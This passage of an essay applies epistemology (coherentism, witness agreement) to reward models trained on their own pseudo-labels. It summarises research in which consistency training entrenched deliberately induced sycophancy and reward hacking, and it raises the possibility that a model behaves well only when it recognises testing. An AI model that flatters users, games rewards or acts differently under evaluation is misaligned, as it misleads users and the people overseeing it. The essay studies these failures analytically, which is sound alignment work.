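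Coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, faces a more general version of this problem. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a set of beliefs, so it gives no reason to think the set matches the world. The alternative systems objection is that many incompatible sets can be equally coherent. Reward models provide an exact example of the second objection, because reversing the sign of every score reverses the ranking but leaves the model's confidence and consistency unchanged.

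A debate about witnesses helps to show when agreement counts as evidence. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, as long as each has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they need none. Suppose that witnesses report a claim A. If their reports are independent once we know whether A is true, Bayes' rule gives

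odds of A after two reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂

where L₁ is the probability of the first report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false, and L₂ is the same ratio for the second report. A report with no credibility leaves the odds unchanged on its own, so its ratio is 1. Multiplying any number of ones still gives 1, so on these assumptions Lewis was right.

The same formula shows what happens when judges agree that one answer in a pair is better, if both answers were equally likely to be better at the start:

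| Accuracy of each judge | One verdict | Two agreeing verdicts | Five agreeing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% |

Agreement strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, so if they are wrong more often than right, agreement makes the verdict less likely to be correct.

The calculation also assumes that the judgments are independent, and pseudo-labels are not. A model that retrains on its own verdict and then repeats it is like a witness who reads the earlier testimony before giving evidence. Averaging eight verdicts from one model can remove random variation, but not an error that affects all eight. Lewis's argument also relied on the huge number of false stories a witness might have told, which makes it unlikely that witnesses would agree on one by chance. A preference pair allows only two verdicts, so two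 judges who guess at random will agree half the time.

### What coherentists reply

Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer Brandt by pointing to the process of reaching it. T. M. Scanlon stresses that people learn more about their judgments, and may change them, as they look for principles to explain them. A view that has survived many counterexamples and rival theories is usually more credible than one that nobody has examined. This is a fair defense of wide equilibrium, but it gives little reason to trust judgments from a training loop that includes no counterexamples or rival theories.

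Most coherentists respond to the isolation objection by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour relied on beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptions do. If such beliefs have some credibility of their own, the theory becomes weak foundationalism, where coherence can strengthen support for a belief but can't create it. Others question the mathematics. Michael Huemer has proposed different definitions of independence and lack of credibility under which coherence can raise the probability of a claim, but he has not shown that it must. Ted Poston argues that Lewis wins only because the debate is expressed in terms of probability.

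More coherence doesn't guarantee more truth, even when the reports are independent and individually credible. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that for every standard measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets of reports is sometimes no more probable than the other, even when the reports are equally reliable. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that the more coherent set is still more probable in most cases.

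Disagreement among a model's own judgments is more informative than agreement. If a reward model prefers answer a to answer b, then prefers b to a when their order is swapped, at least one verdict is wrong, and we can tell without a human label. Consistency checks can therefore find errors, even if passing them proves little.

### Borrowed credibility

Weak foundationalism fits reward models best, so it matters whether pseudo-labels have any credibility before the loop makes them agree. In some areas they do. Without human labels, base models matched at least 81% of crowdworkers' judgments of everyday behaviour. But this credibility comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text, who had been helped, insulted and lied to, and from the labelers, who had read the answers they compared. The network has never experienced help or harm itself, and retains only some of what those people recorded.

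A model's judgments can be evidence even when their credibility comes from the data it learned from, just as a good summary of a hundred witness statements is evidence about a crime although its author saw nothing. But the summary shouldn't be counted as another witness, and a self-training loop comes close to doing that when it trains on its own pseudo-labels.

The credibility of a pseudo-label also varies by subject. A model that predicts ordinary moral judgments well may have learned much less about a dispute on which the writers disagreed. When Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on the factual accuracy of political statements, most of the methods followed political leaning instead. A pseudo-label with 90% confidence could therefore be good evidence on one topic and nearly worthless on another.

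### Extension, evidence and authority

Even human labels can be worth following for different reasons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that an annotator might have:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If the designers disagree with a label, they can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Annotators provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community believes. It would be irrational for the designers to ignore this information just because they disagree.
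- **Authority.** Annotators have the standing to decide, as a jury or legislature does. Their choice gives the designers a reason to act even if it isn't evidence that the choice is correct.

Coyne argues that different questions need different roles. The last column of this table applies that advice to pseudo-labels:

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What would justify using a pseudo-label |
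|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension, possibly with evidence | It matches what the designers would choose |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | The model has a good record on doses that experts have checked |
| Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? | Evidence about community standards | The model predicts how opinion in the community divides |
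| Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | People with the standing to decide have agreed to let the model decide |

A machine can learn a concept's extension, the set of cases it applies to, fairly easily. Designers can label a few hundred pairs, compare the model's verdicts with their own on other pairs, and correct the differences. The model's verdicts can also be evidence without the model understanding what it judges, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. But the verdicts have to track the fact in question, and the loop's own confidence can't show whether they do.

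Self-training can also erase disagreement about community standards, where the correct answer may be that opinion is divided. Coyne recommends recording the share of people who hold each view. Suppose that 60% of a community prefers one of two answers, and the model correctly gives that answer a 60% chance of being preferred. A self-training loop with a confidence threshold of 0.8 will discard the pair of answers, and one without a threshold will train the model towards certainty that the majority's answer is better.

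Accuracy alone doesn't give a model authority. On Coyne's account, annotators can gain authority if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to accept their decisions. A reward model isn't a member of the public, and its training text isn't a representative sample of opinion. Even a perfect prediction of how citizens would vote would only be evidence about the vote and wouldn't have the vote's authority. Giving a model the power to decide needs a separate argument, for example that citizens delegated a limited task to it and can overturn the results.

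Coyne's account of constitutional AI is less strict. The designers' choice of principles is a form of extension, and the model's application of them may count as evidence or authority, depending on what the model draws from its training text. When a representative group writes the principles, the model extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'. The public then has some authority over the rules, but the model still decides cases the rules leave open.

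The distinction also affects who is responsible. Coyne warns of companies that claim to defer to independent annotators while keeping control, so that they appear less to blame. Self-labeling makes this easier, because a developer can say that the model reached its own conclusions even though the developer chose the seed labels, prompts and threshold.

### The case for training on consistency

Consistency may still be a useful aim for training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency because some faults can't be seen in any single answer. If a model tells one user that a tax cut would help and another that it would hurt, each reply may look reasonable, and only comparing them shows that the model is agreeing with what each user already believes.

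Their proposal scores groups of answers together. A consistency function φ equals 0 if the answers are related as they should be and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency matters. For the tax question, φ would be −1 whenever the user's stated opinion changed the substance of the answer. Checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct one, and it may need no answer key.

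A model learning from its own evaluations is a special case, in which its behaviour has to match its judgments of that behaviour. Pres and colleagues note that this kind of self-improvement depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to write. They also acknowledge that a model could satisfy φ by giving vague, overcautious answers that never contradict one another, so they recommend combining φ with ordinary training on outside data or rewards, or at least keeping the model close to its starting point. This supports using consistency to supplement outside evidence, but gives little support to training on consistency alone.

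They also consider the risk that strong consistency training could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. Such a model might recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour should be easier to inspect. This is true if the descriptions are honest, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee honesty.

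### Consistently wrong

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model's faults are themselves consistent. They deliberately trained open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven methods that reward agreement among a model's outputs or internal states. Five of the methods have the model generate its own training labels. Across all seven, the share of runs in which the fault became less common was:

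| Fault | Runs with improvement |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, such as on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy, or confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem | 25% |

Sycophancy stayed the same or got worse in three-quarters of the runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms, so pressure for a model's judgments to agree tends to disrupt it, while sycophantic replies mostly follow the same pattern of praise and confirmation. In support, they found that the labels from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

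A control experiment suggests that revision, rather than self-training itself, made the models more sycophantic. When models trained on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no selection or revision, the rate of sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. When they revised their drafts first and trained on the results, it rose by 7.8 points.

An outside judge is a useful check only if it doesn't share the model's fault. Africa and Mani also selected answers with a Skywork reward model, which had learned from human-checked preferences, and sycophancy still increased.

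Because the researchers created these faults on purpose, the results don't show how often consistency training harms ordinary models. In the Llama models they compared, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed in instruction-tuned ones. Earlier work found that two of the seven methods reduced sycophancy in models that already usually answered well. Both findings fit the witness calculation, in which agreement helps reliable judges and harms unreliable ones. The models wrote answers instead of choosing between two, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

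Developers can't tell from a self-training loop's agreement with itself which kind of judge it has. Daniels's independence constraint suggests looking for evidence that doesn't come from the judgments under test. Developers could ask people to label a random sample of the pairs that passed the threshold, without showing them the model's verdicts. If people disagreed with the model on 20 of 200 pairs, the estimated disagreement rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about four points. For medication doses, experts could check the verdicts against clinical evidence. For political questions, the sample would measure only how often the model disagrees with the labelers, and the developers would still have to explain why those people should decide.
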